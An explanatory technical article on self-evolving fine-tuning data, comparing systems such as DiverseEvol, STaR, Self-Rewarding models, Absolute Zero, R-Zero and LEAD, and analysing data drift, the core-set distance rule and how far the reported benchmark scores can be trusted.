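# Self-evolving training sets: how models select their own fine-tuning data, and the risks of drift

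## What a self-evolving training set is

A self-evolving training set is a set of fine-tuning examples that the model being trained selects or adds to over several rounds. In each round, the current model chooses or generates data, developers train on that data, and the resulting model does the same in the next round. Researchers call this practice self-training, self-improvement, self-evolution, or self-play, terms that overlap but don't mean exactly the same thing.

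Fine-tuning is the second stage of building a language model. In the first stage, pretraining, developers train a network to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any passage but is often poor at doing what a user asks. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, using a far smaller set of examples. In instruction tuning, the best-known kind, each example pairs an instruction ("summarise this letter in two sentences") with a response worth imitating. Other schemes use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces a batch of answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

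The model "chooses" its data only in a loose sense. A program runs the model on the candidate examples, collects numbers from it, and applies a selection rule that people wrote beforehand. The numbers may be the model's confidence in an answer, a score it generated when prompted to grade a response, or an embedding, which is the list of numbers the model uses to represent a text. Similar texts tend to have similar embeddings, so a program can use them to measure how similar two examples are. Training changes the embeddings, so two examples with similar embeddings in round one may have very different ones in round three, which is the argument for selecting again each round instead of once at the start.

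The most obvious reason to use a self-evolving training set is to save money. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, wanted to train models on worked reasoning but judged it too expensive to have people write it for every interesting kind of problem. Another reason is that existing data can be redundant. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evolved Diverse Data Sampling for Efficient Instruction Tuning*, report that less than 8% of an existing instruction set can train a model about as well as the whole set, which suggests that much of a large set is redundant. A third reason is that human supervision is limited. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, argue that expert annotation is hard to scale because there are only so many experts, and that people may have little left to teach a model that has caught up with them. Zhao, Wu and colleagues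 (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, raise the same concern about human-written tasks, though they call the case of a model surpassing humans hypothetical.

These reasons call for different remedies. Choosing better from existing data addresses redundancy but not a shortage, which requires the model to write something new. Most of the worry about drift concerns loops that generate data, which train the model on text it wrote itself. Loops that only select data never do this.

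### Three questions to ask of a scheme

Schemes differ in who writes the examples, who or what selects them, and what carries over from one round to the next. Five well-known systems illustrate a fair range of these differences.

DiverseEvol, the system of Wu and colleagues, starts from a source pool, a fixed collection of existing instruction-response pairs, and each round adds the pairs whose embeddings lie farthest from anything already in the training set. The model writes nothing. (Other models had written two of the three pools they used, but before the loop began.)

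STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, starts from questions with known answers. The model writes out its reasoning, and the program keeps it if it ends in the right answer. If the model fails, it tries again with the right answer as a hint, and the program removes the hint from the training example. On a multiple-choice question with five options, bad reasoning will sometimes reach the right answer, and because the program checks only the final answer, that reasoning goes into the training set too.

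In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model score its own responses without reference answers. A fixed model writes new prompts. The model being trained writes four responses to each, then is prompted to act as a judge and scores them out of five. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a preference pair, and the model is trained to favour the higher-scoring one.

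In Absolute Zero, one model acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the true output. The solver sees part of this and has to work out the rest, which may be the output, a suitable input, or the program itself. Python also checks the solver's answer. The proposer gets no reward for a task that the solver always or never solves. For other tasks, it gets more reward the less often the solver succeeds.

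*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses two copies of one base model, called the Challenger and the Solver, and does not use Python. The Challenger writes mathematics questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, a model-produced answer that training treats as correct. Before a deduction for repetitive questions, the Challenger's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the share of the ten answers that match the most common one. The reward is therefore highest when half the answers match. From 8,000 such questions, the program keeps those on which three to seven answers agree. This method uses agreement as a stand-in for correctness, but when five of the ten answers match, all five may be wrong.

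*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) lists R-Zero as an "ungrounded" baseline and Absolute Zero as a "grounded" one. A loop is grounded if it has a verifier, which is a check on correctness that does not rest on a model's opinion. Python and STaR's answer key are verifiers, but a majority vote among the Solver's answers is not.

In the table, "the model" means the model under training.

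| Scheme | Who writes the examples | Who or what selects them | Data between rounds | Weights between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiverseEvol | People or other models, beforehand | The model's embeddings, through a distance rule | Added | Restarted |
| STaR | Existing dataset (questions, answers); the model (reasoning) | Answer key | Replaced | Restarted |
| Self-Rewarding | A fixed model (prompts); the model (responses) | The model's own marks | Replaced | Continued |
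| Absolute Zero | The model (tasks); Python (true outputs) | Python | Added | Continued |
| R-Zero | Challenger (questions); Solver (pseudo-labels) | Agreement among the Solver's answers | Replaced | Continued |

The choices in the last two columns affect how mistakes carry over from one round to the next. If developers go back to the original pretrained weights every round, a mistake can reach the next model only through the data, so deleting the bad examples removes it. If they continue from the latest weights, the mistake can also persist in the weights, where it is much harder to find and remove. Zelikman and colleagues restart from the original weights to avoid overfitting, which is when a model fits its training examples too closely to do well on new ones. Adding new data keeps the early examples in the training set, while replacing the old data makes each round depend on whatever the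 latest model produced.

R-Zero comes closest to a closed loop, in which all new training data come from the model itself. "Zero data" here means only that no fresh outside data are added. The base model had already been pretrained on a vast amount of human text, and people wrote the prompt used to generate the Challenger's competition-style problems.

The categories also overlap. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* keeps R-Zero's loop but shows the Challenger a few human-written examples, and trains on human and synthetic questions of medium difficulty. *LongZero* (2026) applies the zero-data approach to reasoning about long texts. Readers can infer little from the name "self-evolving" about what a loop can get wrong, because many methods called that still need demonstrations, labels, environment feedback or a verifier, according to *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding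 RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (2026).

### Drift

Drift is movement of the training data or the model away from the distribution the developers intended. It builds up over rounds and can happen by narrowing or by corruption.

Narrowing is loss of variety. For example, a loop might train a model on its own correct solutions to quadratic equations. At the start, the model uses the standard formula on seven problems in ten, factorises on two and completes the square on one. If the formula also goes wrong least often, the filter keeps a slightly larger share of the formula solutions than of the others, and the next model uses the formula a little more. After enough rounds, completing the square has vanished. A check on correctness would not detect this loss, because every solution in the training set is right.

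Corruption is the build-up of wrong, meaningless or unwanted examples. Suppose a loop relies on majority votes and its model wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year in six answers out of ten. The vote makes this error the pseudo-label, training rewards it, and next time nine answers in ten agree on it. R-Zero's filter would then discard the question as too easy, but the error would already be in the weights.

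A loop that only selects examples can narrow the training set if its selection rule keeps favouring one sort of example. It can also pick up bad examples already in the source pool, but it can't add new errors to the pool. A loop that generates examples can both narrow the training set and add new errors. Researchers use the term "model collapse" for the progressive loss of the original data distribution when models train on earlier models' output.

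Training a model on its own output is much older than language models. In 1965 Scudder analysed a pattern-recognition machine that used "its own output instead of a teacher", and showed that it never quite matches the ideal detector but does almost as well in practical cases. Thirty years later Yarowsky, in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, described a program that learned to tell living plants from factories in 7,538 uses of the word "plant". The program first labelled 188 of them using two seed words, "life" and "manufacturing". It then trained a classifier on those, used it to label more, added the confident labels to the training set, and repeated the cycle. Accuracy across the words tested was above 96%. The program could correct some of its own bad labels because a word nearly always keeps one sense within a document. Systems that grew word lists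 from their own extractions had more trouble. A system that added "Mercury" to a list of planets might start matching sentences about metals and go on to add "lead" and "zinc", a problem researchers called semantic drift. McIntosh and Curran (2009), in *Reducing Semantic Drift with Bagging and Distributional Similarity*, found that results depended heavily on the seed words. Pooling many samples of seeds reduced the drift, but it still appeared in later rounds, and they had to add a separate filter to catch it.

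### Measures

Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt. Pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each problem in a test, and its attempts are independent. Its pass@1 is 20%, and its pass@10 is about 89%, since the chance of failing ten times in a row is about 11%. Now suppose that after training, it solves half the problems every time and the other half never. Its pass@1 has risen to 50%, but its pass@10 has fallen to 50%. Someone who measured only pass@1 would see a large improvement and miss that the model can no longer solve half the problems.

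Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. It is high when many next words are plausible and near zero when one word has almost all the probability. Entropy collapse is a steep fall in entropy during training, after which the model gives nearly the same answer on every attempt. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) includes it among five research questions about Absolute Zero. Some fall is normal, because a model should become more confident as it improves at a task. Low entropy therefore suggests that the model's outputs have narrowed, but pass@k is a better test of whether the model has lost anything useful.

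KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. To compare two language models, it takes outputs sampled from the first, divides the probability the first model gives each output by the probability the second gives it, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero if the models are identical. Swapping the models generally changes the result, so KL divergence isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. Researchers use it to track how far a model has moved from its starting point, and also as a penalty during training. In Huang and colleagues' formula, the penalty compares the new model with the version just before it. This discourages large steps, but many small steps in the same direction can still take the model far from its starting point. KL divergence also doesn't measure whether a change was good or bad.

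### Kinds of evidence

Independent comparisons set self-chosen data against a random sample of the same size, which is the fair test of whether a selection rule is worth the computation it uses. But when all the candidates come from a fixed pool, the result has little bearing on drift caused by errors in data the model writes itself.

In *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) prove that in a form of linear regression, early rounds can remove more noise than signal while later rounds wear the signal away, so error falls and then rises. This result is certain within its assumptions, but it can't be used to determine when a language model should stop. It does show that a loop can improve for several rounds and then get worse with no change in the procedure.

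Long runs let researchers observe drift in real language models as it happens. But the questions, labels and weights all change together, so a falling score could have several causes. To separate them, a researcher has to change one part of the loop, for example by mixing real data back in each round, and keep the rest fixed. This gives much stronger evidence about causes, at least for the models and tasks in the experiment.

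Safety tests are meant to detect changes that mathematics and coding scores would miss, such as a model refusing fewer harmful requests while still solving problems as well as before. Company reports cover the models people use, but the companies decide what to publish. Without a second model trained outside the loop for comparison, outsiders can't tell how much of the result the loop produced.

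## How DiverseEvol chooses its data

DiverseEvol is the easiest of the five systems to analyse, because the model never trains on anything it wrote.

### The loop

Wu and colleagues ran the loop with LLaMA-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights that Meta released in early 2023. A run goes like this:

1. The program draws 100 examples at random from the source pool. These are the first training set.
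2. It fine-tunes the pretrained LLaMA on the training set, going through the set three times.
3. It runs the fine-tuned model on every example in the pool. At each token (a word or part of a word) the network computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The average of these over all the tokens in an example is the example's embedding.
4. For each example outside the training set, it finds the distance to the nearest example inside.
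5. It adds the 100 examples for which that distance is largest.
6. It discards the fine-tuned weights and goes back to step 2 with the larger training set.

The program makes ten additions. That gives eleven models, the first trained on 100 examples and the last on 1,100.

In the early rounds, fine-tuning has hardly changed the model that supplies the embeddings. Wu and colleagues used a batch size of 128, so the weights are updated once for every 128 examples. The first 100 examples fit into a single batch, so three passes over them produce about three small updates. Even the last model gets only about 26 updates. Selection follows what the paper calls "the model's current understanding", nearly all of which comes from pretraining at the start.

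### The distance rule

Steps 4 and 5 apply a max-min rule. Let P be the training set, Q the examples still outside it, and Δ(i, j) the distance between the embeddings of examples i and j. The next example to add is

arg max over i in Q of [ min over j in P of Δ(i, j) ]

The part in brackets is the distance from candidate i to its nearest neighbour in the training set. The "arg max" picks the candidate for which that distance is largest.

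Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, used this rule to decide which images people should label from a large unlabelled collection when the budget covered only some of them. They wanted a core-set, a small subset that trains a model nearly as well as the whole collection would. They reasoned that if every image lies close to some labelled image, a classifier that does well on the labelled ones should do well on the rest.

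This turns the choice into the K-center problem, which is to pick K points, called centres, so that the largest distance from any point to its nearest centre (the covering radius) is as small as possible. Finding the best centres exactly is NP-hard, so the computation can become impractical as the collection grows. Sener and Savarese therefore began with a greedy method, which repeatedly makes the point farthest from its nearest centre a new centre and recomputes the distances.

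DiverseEvol's pseudocode, as Wu and colleagues printed it, doesn't recompute the scores after each pick. It scores all 100 picks in a round against the training set as it stood when the round began. To see why this matters, suppose the examples lie on a line, the training set contains only the point 0, the candidates are 3, 9 and 10, and the program may pick two.

Both versions pick 10 first. The printed version still measures distances to the old training set, which are 3 and 9 for the remaining points, so it picks 9 second. The greedy version now counts 10 as a centre. That puts 9 at a distance of 1 from its nearest centre, while 3 is still 3 away from 0, so it picks 3 second. The printed version ends up with two near-duplicates and leaves 3 uncovered at a distance of 3, whereas the greedy version leaves only 9 uncovered, at a distance of 1.

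The pseudocode matches the objective that Wu and colleagues wrote down, which is to maximise the sum of the new examples' distances to the old training set. The picks 10 and 9 give a sum of 19, while 10 and 3 give 13. But this isn't the K-center objective, and on a real pool the two could select very different examples. If a pool held a hundred nearly identical requests to reformat a table, far from everything else, the printed rule could fill a whole round with them. The next round would correct for this, since those requests would then be in the training set.

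The README for DiverseEvol's released code doesn't show which version produced the results. It names the sampling method as "KCenterSampling" and credits a Python library, DeepAL, for the sampling logic. Huang (2021), in *DeepAL*, describes the library's core-set option as using k-means and k-medians, which are different methods again. The usual greedy version, as in scikit-activeml's *CoreSet*, measures distance to both labelled and newly selected examples. Wu and colleagues cite Sener and Savarese for their method and write that each new example should be a "unique center", so they may well have run the greedy version and simplified the description in the paper. The selection routine in the code would show which version they ran, so it is the first place to look when repeating the work.

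### What the guarantee covers

The greedy method is guaranteed to reach a covering radius at most twice the smallest possible with the same number of additions. This holds for any ordinary measure of distance, including distance between a language model's embeddings.

The factor-of-two guarantee depends on recomputing the distances after each pick. In the example on the line, the best possible radius is 1, but the printed version gives 3, more than twice as large. The guarantee also covers only one round at a time, because the next fine-tuning changes all the embeddings.

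Sener and Savarese also proved a result about learning. Take a collection of n examples and a chosen subset that covers it with radius δ. With probability at least 1 − γ, the average loss (the measure of error that training reduces) on the whole collection differs from the average loss on the subset by at most

δ(λ₁ + λ₂LC) + √(L² log(1/γ) / 2n)

Here C is the number of classes and L is the largest possible loss. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ limit how quickly the loss and the true class probabilities can change between neighbouring inputs. The second term shrinks as the collection grows, so for a large collection the bound depends mainly on the radius. The number of labelled examples doesn't appear in the bound, so an extra label improves it only by reducing the radius, which is the formal argument for choosing spread-out examples.

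Very little of this carries over to instruction tuning. The theorem assumes that the model has zero loss on the subset, which Sener and Savarese admit is not entirely realistic. Their proof that image networks satisfy the conditions uses a different loss from the one they trained with. The bound also gets weaker as C, the number of classes, grows. They give this as the reason the method helped less on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, than on CIFAR-10, which has ten. A language model in effect chooses among tens of thousands of classes for each token of a response.

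*Data-Efficient Learning via Clustering-Based Sensitivity Sampling* (2024) similarly argues that the bounds are weak, require strong assumptions about how embeddings relate to loss, and apply only to classification. DiverseEvol therefore inherits at most the geometric guarantee. Its training set may cover the pool well, as measured by the embeddings, but no theorem connects that coverage to better answers.

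DiverseEvol also has a different purpose. Sener and Savarese selected unlabeled data to reduce the cost of labeling. In DiverseEvol, a data point is an instruction together with its response, and the embedding averages over all of its tokens. The responses therefore have to exist before the program can choose among them, so choosing fewer doesn't reduce the cost of writing them.

### The results

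Wu and colleagues used three source pools. Databricks-Dolly has 15,011 examples written by people. The other two have 52,002 examples each, with responses generated by OpenAI's text-davinci-003 in one and by GPT-4 in the other. The team tested the models on open-ended questions from Vicuna-Bench, Koala-Bench and WizardLM-Bench.

Questions like these have no answer key, so GPT-4 graded the answers. For each question, it compared an answer from the model under test with one from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and scored each out of ten. Its prompt listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail as criteria. The relative score is the model's total score as a percentage of ChatGPT's. Wu and colleagues ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, because GPT-4 may favour whichever comes first.

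Wu and colleagues compared the distance rule with random selection and with two older rules that select examples where the model's predictions are uncertain. Least-confidence sampling picks the example whose most likely label has the lowest probability. Margin sampling picks the one with the smallest gap between the two most likely labels. For example, a classifier might give one photo 50% for cat, 45% for dog and 5% for fox, and another 40% for cat and 20% each for dog, fox and wolf. Least-confidence sampling picks the second photo, because 40% is below 50%. Margin sampling picks the first, because its gap is 5 points and the second photo's is 20. For text, they applied both rules to the model's scores for successive tokens. For least confidence, they averaged the top score across the sequence.

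The table gives the best relative score for each method, with the number of training examples behind the DiverseEvol score in brackets.

| Source pool | Benchmark | DiverseEvol | Random | Full pool | Margin | Least confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly (people) | Vicuna | 79.69 (700) | 73.06 | 73.84 | 69.67 | 46.68 |
| Dolly (people) | Koala | 62.29 (1,100) | 53.11 | 57.90 | 52.29 | 36.01 |
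| Dolly (people) | WizardLM | 62.94 (700) | 56.02 | 58.73 | 53.53 | 40.08 |
| text-davinci-003 | Vicuna | 79.16 (1,000) | 75.43 | 73.03 | 68.98 | 64.27 |
| text-davinci-003 | Koala | 66.95 (1,100) | 62.33 | 69.50 | 55.22 | 43.27 |
| text-davinci-003 | WizardLM | 63.08 (700) | 58.60 | 61.59 | 53.98 | 49.26 |
| GPT-4 | Vicuna | 91.69 (400) | 90.21 | 90.28 | 82.43 | 79.11 |
| GPT-4 | Koala | 79.01 (1,100) | 77.31 | 80.33 | 63.10 | 55.57 |
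| GPT-4 | WizardLM | 73.36 (1,000) | 71.95 | 75.00 | 65.01 | 58.33 |

DiverseEvol beats random selection in all nine rows and training on the full pool in six. The most quoted result is the first row, where training on 700 chosen examples scores 79.69, compared with 73.84 for training on all 15,011.

But 700 examples drawn at random score 73.06 in the same row, less than a point below the full pool. On the text-davinci-003 pool, 800 random examples beat all 52,002 on Vicuna-Bench. Much of the finding that less than 8% of the data is enough therefore doesn't depend on how the program chose the 8%. The benefit of the distance rule is the difference between the DiverseEvol and random columns, which varies widely by pool: 6.6 to 9.2 points on Dolly, 3.7 to 4.6 on the text-davinci-003 pool, and 1.4 to 1.7 on the GPT-4 pool.

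The last two pools contain the same instructions and differ only in the source of the responses. With the better responses, DiverseEvol's lead over random selection fell by more than half on every benchmark. The choice of examples may matter less when nearly all the responses are good. Or a model trained on GPT-4's answers may have less room to improve, because it already scores close to ChatGPT, at least on Vicuna-Bench. Either way, a lead this small is hard to trust. Vicuna-Bench has only 80 questions, so if ChatGPT averages eight or nine marks out of ten, the gap between 91.69 and 90.21 is about ten marks in total.

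The 46.68 for least-confidence sampling reflects badly on the method because it is the score of the model trained on the 100 random starting examples, before the method had chosen any data. None of the ten later additions produced a better model. Sener and Savarese had already found that uncertainty-based rules did worse than random selection on images when the program picked many at once. Their explanation was that the most uncertain examples resemble one another, so a large batch of them leaves most of the collection uncovered.

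### How far to trust the scores

For every column in the table except "full pool", Wu and colleagues tested the successive models from each run on the benchmark and reported the highest score, so they used the test questions to decide when to stop. Each full-pool score comes from a single model. This favours the small training sets even if their models are no better, since the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. For instance, if five models were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of two points, the highest score would be about 2.3 points too high on average.

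On Dolly, the finding doesn't depend on picking the peak. The last model, trained on 1,100 examples, scores 77.90 on Vicuna-Bench, 62.29 on Koala-Bench and 62.15 on WizardLM-Bench, each more than three points above the model trained on the full pool. The finding is weaker on the GPT-4 pool. The only win over the full pool there is by 1.41 points, at a peak of 400 examples, and picking the peak could easily account for that.

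The comparison with random selection is fairer, because it uses the best model from each method. But Wu and colleagues report no repeats, so it's unclear how much the scores vary from run to run. Each run depends on which 100 examples the program happens to draw first. Sener and Savarese repeated their experiments with five different starting sets and showed the spread. All nine comparisons favour DiverseEvol, which is some evidence for it, but they aren't nine independent tests, since models from the same runs were scored on all three benchmarks.

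GPT-4's instructions for judging answers also mention level of detail, which could favour long answers. A training set full of long responses would teach a model to give long answers, so if the distance rule happens to select such examples, some of its lead could come from length. Wu and colleagues don't report the lengths of the chosen responses or of the models' answers. They do acknowledge that GPT-4's biases may have affected the results, and they released both the answers and GPT-4's verdicts so others can check.

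Wu and colleagues present DiverseEvol as a way to reduce the computation that large instruction sets require. The final training set is small, but a full run of the method takes about 50% more computation than training on all of Dolly. Training on an example takes roughly three times as much computation as running the model on it, so three passes through Dolly are equivalent to running the model on 135,000 examples. A full DiverseEvol run trains eleven models on a combined 6,600 examples, three times each, which is equivalent to about 59,000. It also embeds the whole pool ten times, which adds another 150,000. Stopping at 700 examples would reduce the total to about 115,000, slightly less than training on the full pool, but nobody would know to stop there without testing the models first.

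The extra computation might be worthwhile if the 700 chosen examples also worked well for other models, but Wu and colleagues used only LLaMA-7B. They also warn that the distance calculations could use a lot of GPU memory on larger pools. *MADS* (2026), a later method that also uses a model's own activations to keep instruction data varied, identifies the amount of computation required as a main obstacle to applying core-set methods to language models at scale.

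### Does choosing in rounds help?

To test whether selecting again each round matters, Wu and colleagues compared the loop with a version that added the rest of its examples in one step. Both versions started from 100 random Dolly examples and used the same distance rule.

Choosing in rounds did better. On Vicuna-Bench, it scored 69.09 against 67.38 with 300 examples, 79.69 against 73.90 with 700, and 77.90 against 73.21 with 1,100. Its advantage on WizardLM-Bench was 6.48 points with 300 examples but only 1.12 with 700, and on Koala-Bench it was 0.68 with 700.

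In these figures, the main source of the lead over random selection depends on the benchmark. On Vicuna-Bench, a model trained on 700 examples chosen at once scores less than a point above random selection's 73.06, so nearly all of the lead comes from selecting data in rounds. On WizardLM-Bench, the model trained on the one-time set scores 61.82, already 5.8 points above the best random result, and selecting in rounds adds about one more point. If fresh embeddings were the main source of improvement, one would expect the rounds to help more consistently across benchmarks.

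Wu and colleagues credit the improvement to feedback from each newly trained model. That may be right, but the experiment can't show it if the program ran the rule as printed. Under that rule, the one-time version compares all its picks only with the original 100 examples, so it has no way to avoid picking near-duplicates. The version with rounds updates the training set after every 100 picks, which would spread the examples better even if the embeddings never changed. The greedy rule avoids this problem because both versions update after every pick. Running the loop with the first model's embeddings throughout, and updating only the distances, would separate the effect of these updates from that of model feedback, but Wu and colleagues report no such run.

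### Diversity and the Vendi Score

Wu and colleagues argue that the distance rule works because it makes the training set more diverse. They measured diversity with the Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng adapted from a way of counting species in ecology in *The Vendi Score* (2022).

Take n examples and a similarity function that gives 1 for identical examples and 0 for completely dissimilar ones. Put the similarities between all pairs into an n × n table, K, and divide every entry by n. The eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of the resulting matrix describe how its total is divided among independent directions of variation. None is negative, and they add up to 1, so their entropy can be computed as if they were probabilities. The Vendi Score is the exponential of that entropy:

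VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The score can be read as the effective number of different examples. Four identical examples have eigenvalues of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and score 1. Four completely dissimilar examples have eigenvalues of ¼ each and score 4. Two pairs of duplicates, with the pairs completely dissimilar to each other, have eigenvalues of ½, ½, 0 and 0, and score 2. Uneven proportions lower the score, so ninety blue diamonds and ten yellow squares score only 1.38 if the two shapes count as completely dissimilar.

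The score measures only variety. A varied set of gibberish could score highly, and Friedman and Dieng recommend using the score alongside a measure of quality. It also depends on the similarity function. The Dolly subsets that Wu and colleagues built for one experiment contained up to 1,100 examples but scored only between about 3 and 10. Dolly contains more than ten kinds of request, so the embeddings of quite different texts must have been fairly similar. The scores are therefore useful for comparing sets but shouldn't be read as a count of topics.

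Wu and colleagues used the Vendi Score in two ways. First, they tracked it over the rounds and found that DiverseEvol's training set quickly became more diverse than the sets chosen by the other rules. The method nearly guarantees this result, since choosing examples with distant embeddings should produce a set with dissimilar embeddings.

The second experiment is more informative because it doesn't use the distance rule. The researchers drew random subsets of Dolly until they had some with low, medium and high Vendi Scores (around 3 to 4, 5 to 6, and 9 to 10), at sizes of 300, 700 and 1,100, and trained a model on each. At a given size, more diverse subsets generally produced better models, with small exceptions on WizardLM-Bench. The gain was often more than ten relative-score points, most of it between the low and medium groups. Diversity may not be the cause, though. A subset with an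 unusually low score might consist mostly of one kind of task or mostly of short responses, and either could hurt the model by itself. And since most of the gain came from avoiding very low diversity, the experiment is weaker evidence that it helps to be more diverse than an ordinary random sample.

Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* that a reliable measure of diversity must also account for how densely examples fill each region of the embedding space. The distance rule treats gaps of the same size as equal, but a gap in a crowded region means that the training set is missing something common, while one in a sparse region may mean that it's missing a single unusual example.

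### Which drift is possible here

In the first Vendi experiment, DiverseEvol's training set became more diverse than the entire pool it came from. This is a direct sign of drift, since a representative sample wouldn't. In the earlier example, ninety diamonds and ten squares scored 1.38. A sample of five diamonds and five squares scores 2 because it has lost the original proportions. Similarly, the distance rule gives unusual requests a larger share of the training set than they have in the pool.

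This is close to the opposite of narrowing. Rare kinds of example get extra weight instead of disappearing, and once the program has chosen one example, it becomes less likely to choose similar ones. The risk is that the model trains on too few of the ordinary requests that make up most of its work. Wu and colleagues wanted this more even mix, and the benchmark scores suggest that it did no harm at this scale. But if the pool's proportions reflect what users ask for, the training set now matches those requests less closely. The shift is limited, because a program that kept adding examples would eventually take in the whole pool and restore the original proportions. For Dolly that would need about 150 additions, and the run stopped at ten.

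The distance rule can also select too many outliers, which are often mistakes. A response in the wrong language, a page of broken formatting or an instruction cut off halfway tends to lie far from the other examples. Suppose that 260 of the 52,002 examples in a pool are garbled in different ways. A random draw of 1,000 would contain about five of them. If their embeddings are also far from the rest and from one another, the distance rule could take nearly all 260, making up about a quarter of a training set of the same size.

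Something similar happens with images. *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the greedy K-center method chose outliers first and reached representative images only after covering much of the data space. Its early choices included aeroplanes against odd backgrounds, birds half hidden by bushes and photos in which the animal was barely visible. When the collection contained corrupted images, it chose noisy and blurred ones. Small core-sets performed very badly as a result. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025) notes more generally that most selection methods implicitly assume clean data, and that mislabelled or anomalous examples can dominate their choices when the data isn't clean.

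DiverseEvol did well with small sets, which is hard to reconcile with those image results. Perhaps its pools were clean enough, or perhaps a pretrained language model mainly needs to learn how to format an answer, which an unusual example can teach as well as a typical one. Neither would be safe to rely on in a pool scraped from the web. Sener and Savarese knew their method was sensitive to outliers and added a version that could leave a few points uncovered, up to one in 10,000. DiverseEvol's published algorithm doesn't allow this. *Diversify and Conquer*, a later method for choosing instruction data in rounds, groups the pool into clusters, samples from each, and adjusts the clusters' weights every round, which reduces the effect of outliers and filters out clusters of poor data.

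The drop on Vicuna-Bench from 79.69 to 77.90 between 700 and 1,100 examples might be an early effect of outliers piling up, or it might equally be noise. Over the same stretch, WizardLM-Bench fell by less than a point and Koala-Bench rose by 3.5, which doesn't look like a model getting steadily worse. One run with four more additions after the peak isn't enough to tell.

What can't happen in DiverseEvol is the build-up of self-written errors, since the responses are fixed and every round restarts from the pretrained weights.

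A bad example selected from the pool can also indirectly affect which examples are selected later. DiverseEvol fine-tunes the model on the training set, then uses that model's embeddings to choose the next examples. Even if someone deleted a garbled example and retrained the model, the training set would still contain some examples that were chosen only because the garbled one had shifted the distances between embeddings.

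## Independent tests of self-chosen data against random data

In tests by Wu and colleagues, DiverseEvol beat random selection in all nine comparisons, by 1.4 to 9.2 points. But the inventors of a selection method also choose the data pool, the number of examples and the benchmarks. A test is stricter when other researchers compare several methods with random samples of the same size under one setup. Many of these tests include instruction-following difficulty, a method that chooses examples quite differently from DiverseEvol.

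### Instruction-following difficulty

Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) measures how much an instruction helps a model predict the response that goes with it. *From Quantity to Quality* (2023) introduced it. A program computes the model's loss on the response twice, with and without the instruction in front of it, and divides one by the other:

IFD(Q, A) = L(A | Q) / L(A)

Q is the instruction, A is the response, and L is the loss, which is the average of −log p over the response's tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token. If the loss on a response is 2.0 without the instruction and 1.5 with it, the IFD is 1.5/2.0 = 0.75.

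A low IFD score means that the instruction already makes the response much easier to predict, so the model probably has little to learn from the pair. The method therefore selects the pairs with the highest scores. But a score above 1 means that the instruction makes the response harder to predict, which suggests that the two don't belong together. The pairs that IFD ranks as most useful thus score close to pairs that are probably mismatched. *Quality over Quantity* (2026), which selects examples of the chip-design language Verilog, discards every pair that scores 1 or more.

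The program first trains the model briefly on 1,000 examples, ten from each of 100 clusters, to give it some experience of instructions, and then scores the whole pool once. In one pool, ChatGPT rated instructions sampled from the top 5% of scores as more complex and detailed, but less clear, than those from the bottom 5%.

*LEAD* (Lin, Qi and colleagues, 2025) divides perplexities instead of losses. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the ratio of two perplexities depends on the difference between the losses, and this can reverse a ranking. For example, a response whose loss falls from 4.0 to 3.2 is harder than the response above when ranked by the ratio of losses (0.80 against 0.75), but easier when ranked by the ratio of perplexities (0.45 against 0.61). Two papers can therefore both report results for "IFD" from models trained on different examples.

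### LEAD

Lin and colleagues' method, LEAD, selects data repeatedly during training, as DiverseEvol does. It reuses losses already computed during training, so it does not need to run the model over the whole pool each round.

Beforehand, the program sorts the pool into bands by IFD score and divides each band into groups of similar tasks. Each round then has four steps:

1. A bandit algorithm picks one difficulty band. (Bandit algorithms choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, favouring those that have paid well but still trying the others.)
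2. From each task group in that band, the program takes the examples with the highest utility scores.
3. It trains the model on them.
4. It rewards the band according to how far those scores fell, which affects the band's chances in later rounds.

The utility score is called instance-level dynamic uncertainty. In slightly simplified notation, the score of example x in round t is

U_t(x) = (1 − b) · [L_{t−1}(x) + ΔL_t(x)] + b · U_{t−1}(x)

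L_{t−1}(x) is the latest loss on the example. ΔL_t(x) estimates, from earlier gradients, how much the coming update will change that loss. The last term carries over part of the previous score to smooth out noise. The best value of b in the tests was 0.1, so nine-tenths of the score is an estimate of the current loss. In effect, the model trains on the examples it currently predicts worst within the chosen band.

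Lin and colleagues had LEAD choose 15,000 examples from a pool of about 600,000. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 66.6 over four benchmarks when trained on these examples, compared with 57.7 for a random 15,000 and 60.3 for the full pool. The lead over random was 10.8 points on Mistral-7B and 6.1 on Qwen2-7B. Much of the lead comes from TyDiQA, which tests question answering in 11 languages and where LEAD beat random by 22.3 points on Llama, 29.2 on Mistral and 12.6 on Qwen2. On the other three benchmarks, LEAD still beat random by a wide margin, averaging 4.6, 4.6 and 3.9 points respectively.

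Choosing data in rounds explains only part of the difference. With plain loss as the score, Llama reached 63.2 when the program chose data once and 64.3 when it chose repeatedly.

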